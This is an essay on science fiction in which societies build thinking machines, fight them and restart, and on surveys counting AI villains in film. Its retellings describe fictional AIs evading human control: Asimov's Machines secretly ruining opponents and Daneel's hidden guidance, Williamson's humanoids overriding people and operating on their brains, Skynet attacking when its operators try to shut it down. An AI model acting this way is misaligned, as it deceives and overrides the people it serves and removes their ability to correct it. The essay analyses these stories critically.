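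Minutes later the player may be able to prove the Reaper wrong. The quarian fleet is still firing on the geth when Legion, a geth who has served on Shepard's ship, wants to give every geth a full mind of its own. If enough of the player's earlier decisions have gone well, Shepard can persuade the quarians to stop firing. Legion dies completing the upgrade. The geth then welcome the quarians home and help their weak immune systems adjust to the planet. Without a truce, Shepard has to let one people destroy the other.

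A defender of the Catalyst could fairly object that this peace is very new. Javik, a Prothean who slept for 50,000 years, remembers his people's war against thinking machines, and it left him certain that machines cannot be trusted. But the Reapers have made their theory almost impossible to test. They harvest every advanced civilisation before any peace with its machines can last long enough to count as evidence, so they see only the early conflicts.

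Shepard never makes this argument to the Catalyst or even mentions the geth, but chooses from the solutions it presents. One is to destroy the Reapers, which also kills every other artificial mind, including any geth the player has just saved. The Catalyst predicts that people will then build new machines and the conflict will return. Shepard can instead die to take control of the Reapers in the Catalyst's place, or die to merge organic and artificial life throughout the galaxy.

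Many players hated the ending, partly because their earlier choices seemed to have so little effect on it. In June 2012 the developer, BioWare, released an extended version that lets Shepard refuse all the options. If Shepard refuses, the Reapers complete the harvest. A closing scene far in the future suggests that the next civilisation defeated them, using records that Shepard's companion Liara buried on many planets. This ending sacrifices everybody the player knows, but it is the only one in which people beat the Reapers without using the Catalyst's solutions.

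### Terminator and the war that causes itself

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, a computer system built for American defence, has started a nuclear war and is about to lose to the survivors. It sends a robot covered in living flesh back from 2029 to kill Sarah Connor before she gives birth to John, the survivors' leader. The survivors send back a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her, and he becomes John's father. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), engineers have found a chip in the wrecked robot and are using it to develop Skynet. The attempt to prevent John's birth therefore leads to both his birth and Skynet's creation, and the chip has no original inventor.

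The second film also explains that Skynet attacked because its operators had panicked and tried to switch it off when it became self-aware. Sarah, John and a reprogrammed Terminator destroy the laboratory and the old chip. The Terminator's own head contains another chip, so it asks Sarah to lower it into molten steel. Sarah faces the future with hope for the first time. Cameron had filmed a more definite ending, in which she is an old woman in a peaceful park, but left it out.

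In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the plan to prevent the war by destroying one chip has only delayed it. The military has developed Skynet anyway, as software spread across so many ordinary computers that there is no core to blow up. *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), which Cameron co-produced, leaves out the events of that film, and in its story Sarah did stop Skynet. But a different system, Legion, which people built for cyberwarfare, starts almost the same war, with a different woman as the future leader of the resistance.

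The films give different causes for the war. In the second, it follows from a particular discovery, so people can prevent it by destroying the evidence. In the later films, it follows from what armies want, so if the first builder stops, someone else will build the machine. The later explanation is probably more realistic, since rivals often invent the same thing independently. It also suits a studio much better, because it leaves an enemy for the next film even after Sarah destroys the evidence.

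The *Terminator* films fit the cycle only loosely. They keep returning to the years before one war and changing its date, its leaders or the name of the enemy, but they never show society recovering, forgetting and building the machines a second time.

### Horizon Zero Dawn and the deleted archive

The catastrophe in *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017) begins when a swarm of military robots stops responding to orders, though not out of resentment. A company run by Ted Faro sells these robots in the 2060s. They can reproduce, take over other machines and, in an emergency, consume living things as fuel. Faro insisted on security so strong that even his own engineers cannot get in. Breaking the codes would take decades, but the swarm will consume every living thing in little more than a year.

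Elisabet Sobeck, a scientist who used to work for Faro, accepts that everyone will die. She leads the design of GAIA, an artificial intelligence that will finish breaking the codes after the extinction, shut down the swarm, and regrow life from stored seeds and embryos. Governments tell the public that the project is a weapon, so that millions will fight and die to gain time for it. An archive called APOLLO is supposed to teach the new humans everything that people knew before the extinction.

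GAIA works, but Faro deletes the APOLLO archive before anyone can use it. He has decided that knowledge caused the disaster and that the new people will be happier without it. He also kills the project's leaders, who could have restored the archive. The settlers in *Battlestar Galactica* at least agreed to give up their technology, whereas Faro consults nobody and is destroying the evidence of his own guilt.

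The children whom GAIA's machines raise leave their shelters with roughly the education of a five-year-old. A thousand years after Faro, their descendants live in tribes among animal-shaped robots. Aloy, an outcast from one tribe, pieces together the history from recordings in the ruins. Ignorance has not made people peaceful, and the king of another tribe, the Carja, recently sent raiders to capture victims for human sacrifice.

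The risk of another extinction comes from a safety feature. Sobeck's team expected that GAIA might get the new biosphere wrong, so they gave it a subsystem called HADES, which could wipe out a failed attempt and let GAIA start again. Twenty years before the game, a mysterious signal gives HADES a will of its own, and it tries to wipe out a working biosphere. GAIA arranges for the birth of Aloy, a clone of Sobeck, then destroys itself to stop HADES. HADES survives and recruits a cult, whose members take it for a god and dig up Faro's robots for it. They would probably not do this if APOLLO had educated them.

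Aloy defeats HADES with a device made by Sobeck's team, but in the final scene another character captures what remains of HADES. The sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West* (2022), traces the signal to Nemesis, a group of digital minds that rich space colonists had created from copies of themselves and then abandoned. Nemesis hates its makers and is on its way to Earth when the game ends. The colonists had also kept a copy of APOLLO, so the knowledge Faro tried to destroy survived, although his actions left thirty generations without it.

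The tabletop wargame *Warhammer 40,000*, which Games Workshop has published since 1987, sets the pattern in its ancient history, much as *Dune* does. Thinking robots called the Men of Iron served a prosperous human civilisation and then rebelled. Humans won, but the war helped to end their golden age, and the later Imperium forbids thinking machines, which it calls abominable intelligence. Its priests of technology guard old designs that they only partly understand. They use servitors for labour, people whose minds they have largely destroyed and whose bodies they have wired to machinery. Nobody in the setting knows for certain why the Men of Iron rebelled or whether the ban addresses the cause.

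### How many stories are like this?

Works chosen because they contain a war with machines can't show how common such wars are in science fiction. The headline of DW's *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025) reflects a common impression. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) says that most shows about AI failure follow the theme of *Terminator*, in which a huge AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. It gives no count, and its claim covers only stories in which AI fails.

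The best-known survey is by Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They examined 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| AI that fulfils one's desires | People becoming redundant to each other |
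| Power over others | AI turning against us |

Control connects the two columns, since people who hope to dominate others through AI have reason to fear losing control of it. The table shows why the makers of Skynet and Faro's robots belong in the same stories as their victims. It also covers E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", in which people get what they want from a machine and lose interest in one another. But the table classifies ideas, several of which can appear in one work. It doesn't show how often stories include an uprising, let alone how often civilisation starts again afterwards.

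Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* (2025) comes closer to a count. The analysis used a model trained to read more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia, find the AI characters and classify each as friend or foe. AI appears in nearly 15 per cent of mainstream films this decade, after increases in the 1980s and again from the 2010s. It is the villain about half the time, a proportion that has changed little in seventy years.

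"About half" is far less than "almost always". Multiplying the two figures suggests that seven or eight mainstream films in a hundred have an AI villain. Far fewer can contain the whole sequence of rise, war and reset, because many AI villains operate on a small scale. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of a spaceship's crew without affecting the rest of civilisation. On the other hand, a count of villains could miss a purge story like *Erewhon*, where the machines do nothing wrong. The analysis also includes no check of how accurately the model labelled the films, and it can be hard to choose a single label for a film like *Terminator 2*, which has both a heroic AI and a murderous one.

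Peiro and colleagues studied 113 films about robots and AI found on the film database IMDb. They fed 565 pages of plot synopses into software that groups passages by the words they share. The largest of the six groups, with 27 per cent of the classified text, was full of words such as "gun", "shoot" and "run". The researchers named it "antagonist", and it drew mainly on the *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* and the animated film *9*. They named the next largest group, with 22 per cent, "support". It came mostly from *Star Wars*, where robots help people fight other people.

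These are shares of text, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than one with a short one. The grouping also depends more on vocabulary than on plot. *The Matrix* includes a machine war, but it belongs mainly to a group called "rule", which makes up 12 per cent of the text, because its synopses contain so many words like "phone", "answer" and "told".

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) report a much darker figure in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They had a language model list 824 works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, then recall the key moments and suggest alternative decisions. People judged which decisions were acceptable in a smaller set of 51 questions, and the fictional machines had chosen acceptably only 21.2 per cent of the time.

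That does not mean four out of five fictional AIs are villains, because the researchers were collecting dilemmas, and a robot that behaves well throughout a film may never face a memorable one. The list also includes 95 scientific books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, whose imaginary AI turns everything into paperclips. The model also worked from memory and made some mistakes. It described Skynet as launching its missiles to preserve life on the planet, but in the films Skynet sees humans as a threat to itself.

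Fictional AIs appear friendlier when experts choose the works and most of them are books. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) asked six critics and a writer from Japan's main association of science fiction writers to help select 115 fictional AIs. Of these, 93 first appeared in novels; 55 came from Japan and 52 from the United States. The researchers rated each AI on qualities such as consciousness, resemblance to a human and friendliness, and found four broad types. All four averaged above the midpoint for friendliness on a scale from 0 to 1. Humanlike characters such as Astro Boy had the highest average, at 0.84, and the type that includes combat aircraft and HAL had the lowest, at 0.56. Skynet belongs to a group of networked systems that averaged 0.82, so most of the others in that group must have been rated very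 friendly.

These experts were looking for variety, though, and were supposed to include only the original when several AIs had similar characteristics. A plot that a hundred writers had copied might therefore appear only once, so their selection is better at showing the range of what people have imagined than what audiences usually see. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction*, a January 2026 summary of newer research on films, animation, literature and games, likewise describes roles ranging from tool and supporter to equal partner and independent agent, but doesn't measure how common each one is.

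None of this research counts how many stories show a society building thinking machines, collapsing in a war over them and starting again. Hostile and friendly AI are probably both common in films about AI, and about equally so, while stories with the full sequence are probably a small, famous subset.

### What fame leaves out

Most of these samples favor famous works. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (2026) examines nine films, all with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb. Even among these, it finds some in which the threat gives way to coexistence, especially where AI helps with care or management. According to *Position* (2024), a paper about exaggerated claims for AI, Saffari and colleagues started from the 134 highest-rated science fiction films on IMDb and found that 74 of 108 AI robots had a human shape. Humanlike robots are easy for actors to play and for heroes to fight, so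 they may be more common in popular films than in science fiction as a whole.

How common the pattern appears also depends on which machines and films are counted. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) describes a study that left out cyborgs, robotic beings from other planets and other artificially created beings. Applied strictly, that rule could exclude the Terminator, which the films call a cyborg, and the humanlike Cylons. The study also considered only films from Europe, the United States, Canada and Australia, to avoid mixing cultures.

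Peiro and colleagues cite industry figures that show how much such a limit can leave out. American productions took 92.5 per cent of the market in the United States and 69 per cent in Europe. In 2019 China and India sold more cinema tickets than any other countries, but their films circulated mostly at home. Someone who studies the AI films that are well known in London or New York is largely studying Hollywood. A few of those films become shorthand for the whole subject. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work "had a Terminator in it".

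### Other traditions

*Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, collects scholars' writing on AI in many parts of the world. It usefully corrects surveys like Cave and Dihal's earlier one, which takes nearly all its fictional examples from British and American works, with exceptions such as Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* and an ancient Greek epic. The chapters are mostly interpretations by specialists, so they can show that other ways of imagining AI exist but not how common each is.

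Japan is the usual contrast with Hollywood. Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, a robot child who first appeared in 1952, protects people and suffers from their prejudice, and generations of Japanese engineers grew up with him. Commentators often credit Japan's affection for robots to Shinto or Buddhist ideas that objects can have spirits. In *Imagining AI*, Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White look at attempts to build Japanese robots with "heart" and treat the supposed national difference as political. Companies and governments can use it to sell products, which is a good reason not to accept it as a simple fact about Japanese people.

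The Japanese comic *Future* (1967–1968), a volume of Tezuka's series *Phoenix*, also contains the cycle in a very pure form. Humanity has retreated into a few underground cities, some of which leave their decisions to computers. Two of the computers disagree and start a nuclear war that kills nearly everyone. One man, whom the phoenix has made immortal, waits billions of years while life evolves again. Intelligent slugs build a civilisation and destroy it. Then humans reappear, and the phoenix hopes that this time they will learn to use life properly. In the story, the cycle comes from a flaw in intelligent life, including the slugs, and the computers are only how it happens this time.

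In *Nier: Automata* (2017), a Japanese game directed by Yoko Taro, androids built by humans fight machines built by aliens. The machines killed the aliens long ago, and humanity is also extinct, which the androids' commanders hide so that their soldiers will have something to fight for. Both sides keep repeating a war that can no longer benefit anyone who started it. Tezuka's and Yoko's works make it hard to argue that the fear of rise, war and reset is purely Western, although Japanese writers have read and watched plenty of American science fiction.

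In her chapter, Bing Song argues that Chinese philosophy gives people less reason to fear AI as a rival. Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers, she says, generally did not place humans above and apart from nature, and they expected constant change. A new kind of mind is less of an insult to people who never thought humanity should be supreme than to Samuel Butler's Cellarius, who could not bear humanity coming second.

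An old Chinese story in the Daoist book *Liezi* fits her argument. An inventor presents King Mu of Zhou with an artificial man who sings, dances and winks at the king's concubines. The king is furious and wants to execute the inventor, who quickly takes the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The king is delighted and takes it home. The inventor averts a possible purge by showing how the machine works.

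Song is describing intellectual traditions, however, and filmmakers who want a huge audience can ignore them when they need a villain. In *The Wandering Earth II* (2023), one of China's biggest science fiction films, people build a powerful computer to help move the Earth out of danger. A scene during the credits reveals that the computer, now calling itself MOSS, caused several of the disasters that humanity has been struggling to survive.

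Elsewhere, the collection goes beyond the choice between friendly and hostile robots. Anton Pervushin finds both an evil robot and a funny robot in Soviet science fiction. Jason Edward Lewis, writing about Indigenous peoples' ideas of AI, asks what would change if people treated machines as possible relatives, with obligations on both sides, instead of as tools or slaves. Upamanyu Pablo Mukherjee writes about the Bengali stories of the film-maker Satyajit Ray, whose Professor Shonku builds a cheap, loyal robot called Robu. On a trip to Germany, Robu saves Shonku from another scientist's robot, which has taken its maker's place. Despite this betrayal, nobody proposes destroying all the robots.

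## What ways out have the stories tried, and would they last?

Professor Shonku can keep his robot because a single machine caused the trouble in Germany. When the danger is a war that destroys civilisation and may happen again, writers look for a more lasting solution. Their solutions fall into seven types.

| Way out | What it needs | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Enforcement everywhere, for as long as anyone could build the machines | Whatever good the machines would have done, and the freedom of any that already exist | Someone cheats, or people forget the reason and repeal it |
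| Renunciation | Agreement from nearly everyone, including descendants who never saw the war | Medicine and most other useful knowledge | Descendants reinvent the machines without the warning |
| Negotiated peace | Promises that both sides can keep and check | Crimes that go unpunished | One person breaks it, or the old shortage returns |
| Merger | Compatible bodies or minds, and consent | Two separate ways of life | People build new machines that have no part in it |
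| Separation | Plenty of room, and nothing the two sides both want | Each side's knowledge of the other | One side expands, trades or prepares in secret |
| Dispersal | Distance, and settlements that can survive alone | Shared government and mutual help | The pursuers travel as fast as the settlers |
| Rule by benevolent machines | Machines whose aims are right and stay right | The final say over the future | The machines protect the wrong thing and nobody can correct them |

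### Banning the machines

The first season of *Star Trek: Picard* (2020) follows a ban on synthetic beings from its cause to its repeal. In 2385, android labourers at the shipyards on Mars suddenly attack, killing more than 90,000 people and destroying a rescue fleet. Starfleet was building the fleet to evacuate the Romulans, old enemies of humanity's Federation, before their sun exploded. The Federation imposes the ban and abandons the rescue, and Admiral Jean-Luc Picard resigns in protest.

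Fourteen years later, Picard learns that a secret Romulan society, the Zhat Vash, had sabotaged the androids to bring about the ban. Its members had seen an ancient recording that drives many viewers mad, and they took it as a warning that artificial life would lead to the destruction of everyone else. Synthetic beings had actually made the recording for others like themselves, promising that if organic creatures ever persecuted them, an alliance of synthetics would come and wipe out the persecutors. Soji, an android whom the Zhat Vash are trying to kill, builds a beacon to call the alliance. Picard persuades her to shut it down, partly by risking his life for her people, and Starfleet ships arrive to protect them. The Federation then lifts the ban.

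The Zhat Vash nearly caused the extinction they feared, because their persecution gave Soji a reason to call for help. The repeal is fair, since the androids on Mars were not to blame. But the alliance is real, and its machines had begun to arrive when Soji changed her mind. Another android with a grievance could call them again, so the Federation's safety now depends on treating every synthetic being well enough that none wants to.

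Even a small risk of failure adds up over time. Suppose a ban has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each century. It has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years, as the commandment in *Dune* does.

The risk may also grow as other technology improves. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology could possibly give them. Even if nobody pursues a particular invention, progress elsewhere may make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom adds that people may not use a capability they have, so a ban on use could still work. But it would have to restrain more and more people who could break it.

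Renunciation avoids this problem by stopping technological work altogether. In *Battlestar Galactica*, it gives the settlers and their descendants 150,000 years without Cylons, but the descendants never agreed to the plan and don't know it existed.

### Living apart

In Becky Chambers's novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), robots once worked in the factories of Panga, an inhabited moon. They became self-aware, for reasons nobody understands, and stopped working. The humans invited them to join society as free citizens. The robots declined because humans had designed everything they knew, and they wanted to see the wilderness. The humans promised not to follow them and let the robots decide whether the two peoples would ever meet again.

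Two centuries later, Dex, a travelling monk who serves tea and listens to people's troubles, goes into the forest to look for an old hermitage, where a robot called Splendid Speckled Mosscap introduces itself. Mosscap has volunteered to find out how humans are doing and what they need. In the sequel, *A Prayer for the Crown-Shy* (2022), Dex takes Mosscap around the human settlements to ask. Many people already have enough and find the question hard to answer.

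This peaceful parting works because there is nothing to fight over. The humans learned to live without robot labour and left half their continent wild. The robots don't want more land or goods. They let themselves wear out and build new robots from the old parts.

Other stories show what happens without those conditions. Zero One's trade ruined human businesses in *The Animatrix*, the geth lived on a planet the quarians wanted back, and the Cylons used their years of silence to prepare an attack. Panga's humans know as little about what the robots do in the forest as the Colonies knew about the Cylons. Panga's humans are safe because Chambers made the robots kind, but a real society would want some way to check that the robots were peaceful.

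### Peace and merger

A negotiated peace at least requires the two sides to keep talking. The peace at the end of *Battlestar Galactica* collapses within minutes over a murder, and the one in *The Matrix* weakens once the machines run short of power. By then they no longer need Neo's help against Smith, so they have less reason to keep the deal. The peace between the geth and the quarians has a better chance because the geth are helping the quarians live on their planet again, and both would lose something if it ended. But machines that can improve themselves may become so strong that they no longer gain anything from the agreement.

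A merger removes that problem by leaving no separate sides, as with Hera's descendants in *Battlestar Galactica*. Each couple there chose to have children, but in *Mass Effect* Shepard can merge organic and artificial life across the galaxy without asking anybody. In *Picard*, only one person merges. Picard dies after saving Soji's people, and his friends copy his mind, without having asked him, into an artificial body that will age and die like his old one. He seems content, though he is now one of the beings the Federation used to ban.

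### Machines as guardians

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), well-meaning machines have taken over without anyone noticing. In 2052, enormous computers called the Machines plan the economies of the world's four regions. Lately they have been making small mistakes. A steel company produces twenty thousand tons too much, and a canal falls two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government and may secretly be a robot, discovers that the mistakes harm people connected with the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects its members of disobeying the Machines in order to discredit them, and he wants to suppress the Society.

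Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, tells Byerley that the Machines are making the mistakes deliberately. They have widened the First Law of Robotics to protect humanity as a whole, and humanity would suffer without them. They therefore protect themselves by doing a little harm to their opponents, such as making them lose their jobs. They keep this secret because the truth would hurt people's pride. Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost control of its future. Calvin replies that it never had control, because its future had always depended on economic forces, the climate and war.

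Her reply overlooks that the Machines, unlike the climate, identify the people who are trying to resist them and quietly ruin their careers. Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, reads the Machines as an idealised planned economy, with enough computing power to make socialism work, and argues that Asimov makes their actions easier to accept by choosing wealthy, powerful businessmen as the victims. The story would be harder to enjoy if the Machines had ruined a schoolteacher who only wanted a vote.

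Asimov made the guardians' problem much harder in his later novels. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), two robots, Daneel and Giskard, put the wider rule above the Three Laws and call it the Zeroth Law. The Spacers, the people of the first settled worlds, live for centuries surrounded by robot servants, and their societies have stagnated. An enemy of Earth plans to make the planet slowly radioactive. Giskard lets this happen because he believes it will drive Earth's people out to settle the galaxy without depending on robots. He can't be certain he is right, and the strain of breaking the First Law on a guess destroys his brain.

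Daneel survives, and in *Foundation and Earth* (1986) he turns out to have been secretly guiding humanity for some twenty thousand years. His guidance avoids the Spacers' dependence because most people no longer know that robots exist, but this also means they cannot object to it. Daneel also has the same problem as Giskard, since a robot can usually tell whether it is hurting a person but finds it much harder to tell whether an action will hurt humanity over thousands of years.

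Asimov did not think humans had to stay in charge. In a 1976 discussion published as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov* (Ingersoll, 1987), he said of machines that become intelligent enough to replace people, "I think they should." He also warned against assuming that an author believes the point of a story. After years of writing against the fear of robots, he brought it back in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) because he wanted to write the ultimate robot story. In it, two robots must work out which humans deserve obedience. They conclude that they themselves are the worthiest human beings, so the Three Laws should serve robots like them. They reach this conclusion without breaking any of the laws, by changing what "human" means.

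### "To serve and obey"

Jack Williamson had already written the classic warning about guardian machines. In "With Folded Hands", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1947, a man named Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. He finds a new shop full of sleek black robots, the humanoids, whose Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They offer every home a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for lifelong service. Underhill refuses, but his customers want refunds and his bank calls in his loans. When he drives through a red light, a humanoid stops him and says that driving is too dangerous for people.

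Life under the humanoids soon becomes unbearable. Stoddard recounts that they stop Underhill's wife from cooking, because kitchens contain knives and hot surfaces, and from reading novels, because the characters are unhappy. If people cannot bear this much protection, the humanoids operate on their brains to make it bearable.

Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. An earlier discovery of his had led to a war that destroyed his home planet, so he built machines that would guard people from one another and made sure nobody could tamper with them. He now tries to destroy the central brain that controls them, but his weapon fails, and the humanoids take him to hospital and operate on him. He wakes up happy, with no memory of inventing them. Underhill, afraid of the same operation, assures his humanoid driver that he is happy too, and sits with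 folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

The humanoids are the reset in this story. Sledge had seen a war and designed them to prevent another one permanently, and they do. Williamson said in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991) that he had the atomic bomb in mind and that his theme was that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive". He later also saw his own childhood in the story. His family had protected him so carefully that he felt trapped by people he could not hate because he loved them.

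Stoddard observes that Asimov's and Williamson's robots follow nearly the same rules, which put protection above obedience. Taken literally, Asimov's First Law could also justify hiding the kitchen knives, but his robots mostly ignore everyday risks, whereas Williamson's take every one into account. The outcome depends on what the machines count as harm, which neither set of rules defines. Stoddard connects the two writers to the politics of the 1940s, when some Americans saw a growing government as an obedient servant and others saw it taking away their freedom for their own good.

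In Williamson's sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), rebels try to fix the directive. According to the Libertarian Futurist Society (2007), their amendment would forbid the humanoids to serve or defend anyone except at that person's command, or to restrain anyone against his will, "for men must be free". This would let Underhill's wife use her kitchen again, but it would also prevent a humanoid from restraining a murderer, or a general about to start a war like the one that destroyed Sledge's planet. According to Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoid Touch by Jack Williamson*, this attempt also fails, and by then the humanoids number in the billions. Some readers take the ending as approval of the humanoids, while others think it is bitterly ironic.

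### The Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), are the best-known attempt to imagine machine rule that people would enjoy. The Culture is a civilisation of about thirty trillion people spread through the galaxy. Its most powerful members are the Minds, AIs that run its starships and huge artificial habitats. Nobody needs money or has to work, and most people live for three or four centuries. Banks explained the Culture's history and politics in a 1994 essay, *A few notes on The Culture*.

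The Culture has no war between humans and machines in its past, partly because it doesn't enslave its machines. Banks supposes that any job can be done by a machine too simple to be conscious. A computer running a factory is a "glorified calculator" to a Mind, and the Culture exploits it no more than a gardener exploits a bee. The Cylons' makers in *Battlestar Galactica*, by contrast, gave hard labour to machines that could resent it.

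The Minds also have reasons to stay. Other AIs design them to want to live and to find existence rewarding, and they are curious about the galaxy. Banks thinks an AI would find it boring to fill the universe with copies of itself, but he admits that real AIs might want nothing to do with people. A few Culture AIs turn out badly, and can choose between redesign, a more limited role and exile.

The Culture avoids much of what is wrong with the humanoids. It has no laws, and people can take risks. In *Look to Windward* (2000), some people raft on lava, and a few refuse to keep a backup copy of their minds. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to stop him killing again. The drone protects other people from him, whereas a humanoid would also protect him from himself. People who dislike the Culture can leave. When the Culture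 voted to go to war with an alien empire, the Idirans, millions of ships and hundreds of habitats broke away and declared themselves neutral.

Whether humans share power in the Culture is a harder question. Anyone can propose a referendum, and humans and machines have one vote each, but a Mind or another machine usually carries out the result, so a referendum would not restrain the Minds if they stopped caring about people. Starships do not need the humans aboard, whom Banks places "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", though he says that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to them. This is a very comfortable version of what some people in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* looked forward to, which was machines treating them like well-kept horses and dogs. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, calls the Culture a liberal utopia with "dark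 places" of its own.

Banks expected the Culture to last for thousands of generations, and by the time of the novels it has existed for about nine thousand years. He was less hopeful about humanity, telling Jude Roberts in a 2010 interview that humans might be too stupid and aggressive to become like the Culture unless they removed any genes for xenophobia. He said they would also have to develop AIs and "let them be themselves". The Minds still make terrible mistakes. In *Look to Windward*, the Culture's interference in another society has caused a civil war. Banks defended the Culture by saying that it admits this and adjusts its methods. The humanoids, by contrast, never admit a mistake, and Sledge made sure that nobody else could correct one.

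### Who has to win only once?

The Culture's founders escaped powerful states and companies by moving into space, and Banks's account of this is the best argument for dispersal in these works. A government can surround a rebellious town on a planet, but a self-sufficient ship or habitat can leave. Destroying it would also destroy whatever the government hoped to gain from it. Banks accepts that such rebellions may have failed before, but he expects the chance to come again, and the rebels "need only triumph once", while the forces of repression "need to win every time".

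The same asymmetry supports the Scattering in the Dune novels, where an enemy would have to find every group of survivors to wipe out humanity. But it works against a ban, since it takes only one settlement to build the machines. A civilisation would struggle to rely on both strategies, because spreading out makes a ban harder to enforce.

Banks also assumes that the rebels' chances of success do not shrink to nothing. A government that studied each failed rebellion might make the next one harder, and it could keep defeating them for a very long time.

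### The law of averages

In the last scene of *Battlestar Galactica*, the figure who looks like Six makes a similar bet by appealing to the law of averages. Her companion has just named earlier societies that went through the same cycle: Kobol, the first Earth and Caprica (one of the Twelve Colonies). Whether her bet is good depends on assumptions she doesn't mention.

Suppose each cycle has the same 10 per cent chance of ending in escape, regardless of what happened in earlier ones. Suppose also that people always survive to try again and that an escape is permanent. The chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one escape in ten cycles is about 65 per cent. Over 22 cycles, it rises to about 90 per cent. The eleventh attempt still has a 10 per cent chance after ten failures, so it is wrong to invoke "the law of averages", as people sometimes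 do, to claim that a long run of failures makes success overdue.

Now suppose each cycle also has a 5 per cent chance of ending in extinction, with the other assumptions unchanged, which leaves an 85 per cent chance that everything starts again. After ten cycles, there is about a 54 per cent chance that people have escaped, 27 per cent that they are extinct and 20 per cent that they are still repeating the cycle, allowing for rounding. The repetition eventually stops, and because escape is twice as likely as extinction in every cycle, the chance that it ends in escape is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05), or two in three.

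The chance of escape could also change from one attempt to the next. If it starts at 10 per cent and halves after every failure, perhaps because each war uses up resources that the next society needs, the chance of ever escaping is only about 19 per cent, even with unlimited attempts and no extinction. The chance per attempt could instead rise if people pass on what they have learned, as Liara does with her buried records in *Mass Effect*.

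A forum post, *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, allows for such changes by treating history as a series of moves between states. A society might be preindustrial, industrial but unable to wreck itself, or in a "time of perils", as the world has been since it acquired nuclear weapons in 1945. Its prospects depend on its state, so a collapse that leaves libraries and factories standing is different from one that leaves only farms.

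The characters do not know the chance of escape, so they have to estimate it from their failures. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of problem. It assumes that every possible chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, seemed equally likely before the first attempt, and that the true chance is the same each time. After *s* successes in *n* independent attempts, the probability that the next one succeeds is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). This is 1 in 2 before any attempts, 1 in 5 after three failures and 1 in 12 after ten. Repeated failure is evidence that escape is difficult, so it should make the character in the last scene less confident about the next round.

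She could still defend her long-term bet. On Laplace's assumptions, and if people always survive, three failures leave about a 71 per cent chance of at least one escape in the next ten cycles. But those assumptions give no weight to the possibility that escape is impossible. If she had started by giving that possibility a 50 per cent chance, and used Laplace's assumptions for the rest, then after three failures she should be 80 per cent sure that escape is impossible and give the next attempt only a 4 per cent chance.

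Humanity's survival of the earlier wars is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because anyone alive to count the previous cycles will find that humanity survived them all, even if it was very lucky.

All these calculations treat an escape as permanent, but few escapes in the stories are. A ban that eventually lapses only lengthens the gap between wars. A peace with a constant chance of failing each century has even odds of lasting 150,000 years only if that chance is below about 0.05 per cent.

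### Could the cycle go on forever?

Bostrom considers this question outside fiction, for collapses of any kind. He calls a future in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers "recurrent collapse", and lists it alongside extinction, a lasting plateau and a "posthuman" future in which the human condition changes fundamentally. Past collapses were local, so other societies could carry on. A nuclear war or an environmental disaster might bring down a global civilisation, but he finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but never recover from. They would probably rebuild, and the new civilisation would then either last or fall again.

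Bostrom argues that the cycle is unlikely to continue indefinitely, because few causes could sustain it. A cause that affected only some civilisations would eventually miss one. If people had a realistic chance of overcoming the cause, some civilisation would eventually do so. But if the cause were too powerful, it would kill everyone. An endless cycle would therefore need a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism" that cut civilisation down whenever it rose too far but never destroyed it. Even if the cycle lasted many thousands of years, he would expect it to end in extinction, a stable civilisation or a posthuman condition.

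In the calculation with a 5 per cent risk of extinction, the chance that people are still repeating the pattern after fifty cycles is about 0.03 per cent. For the pattern to last, the chances of both escape and extinction would have to be zero or keep shrinking.

Some writers seem to have noticed the difficulty, because they put someone in charge of the cycle. The Reapers in *Mass Effect* and the machines in *The Matrix* decide when each round ends and who is left to begin the next. Cycles managed this way can last a long time, and the characters have someone to defeat or bargain with.

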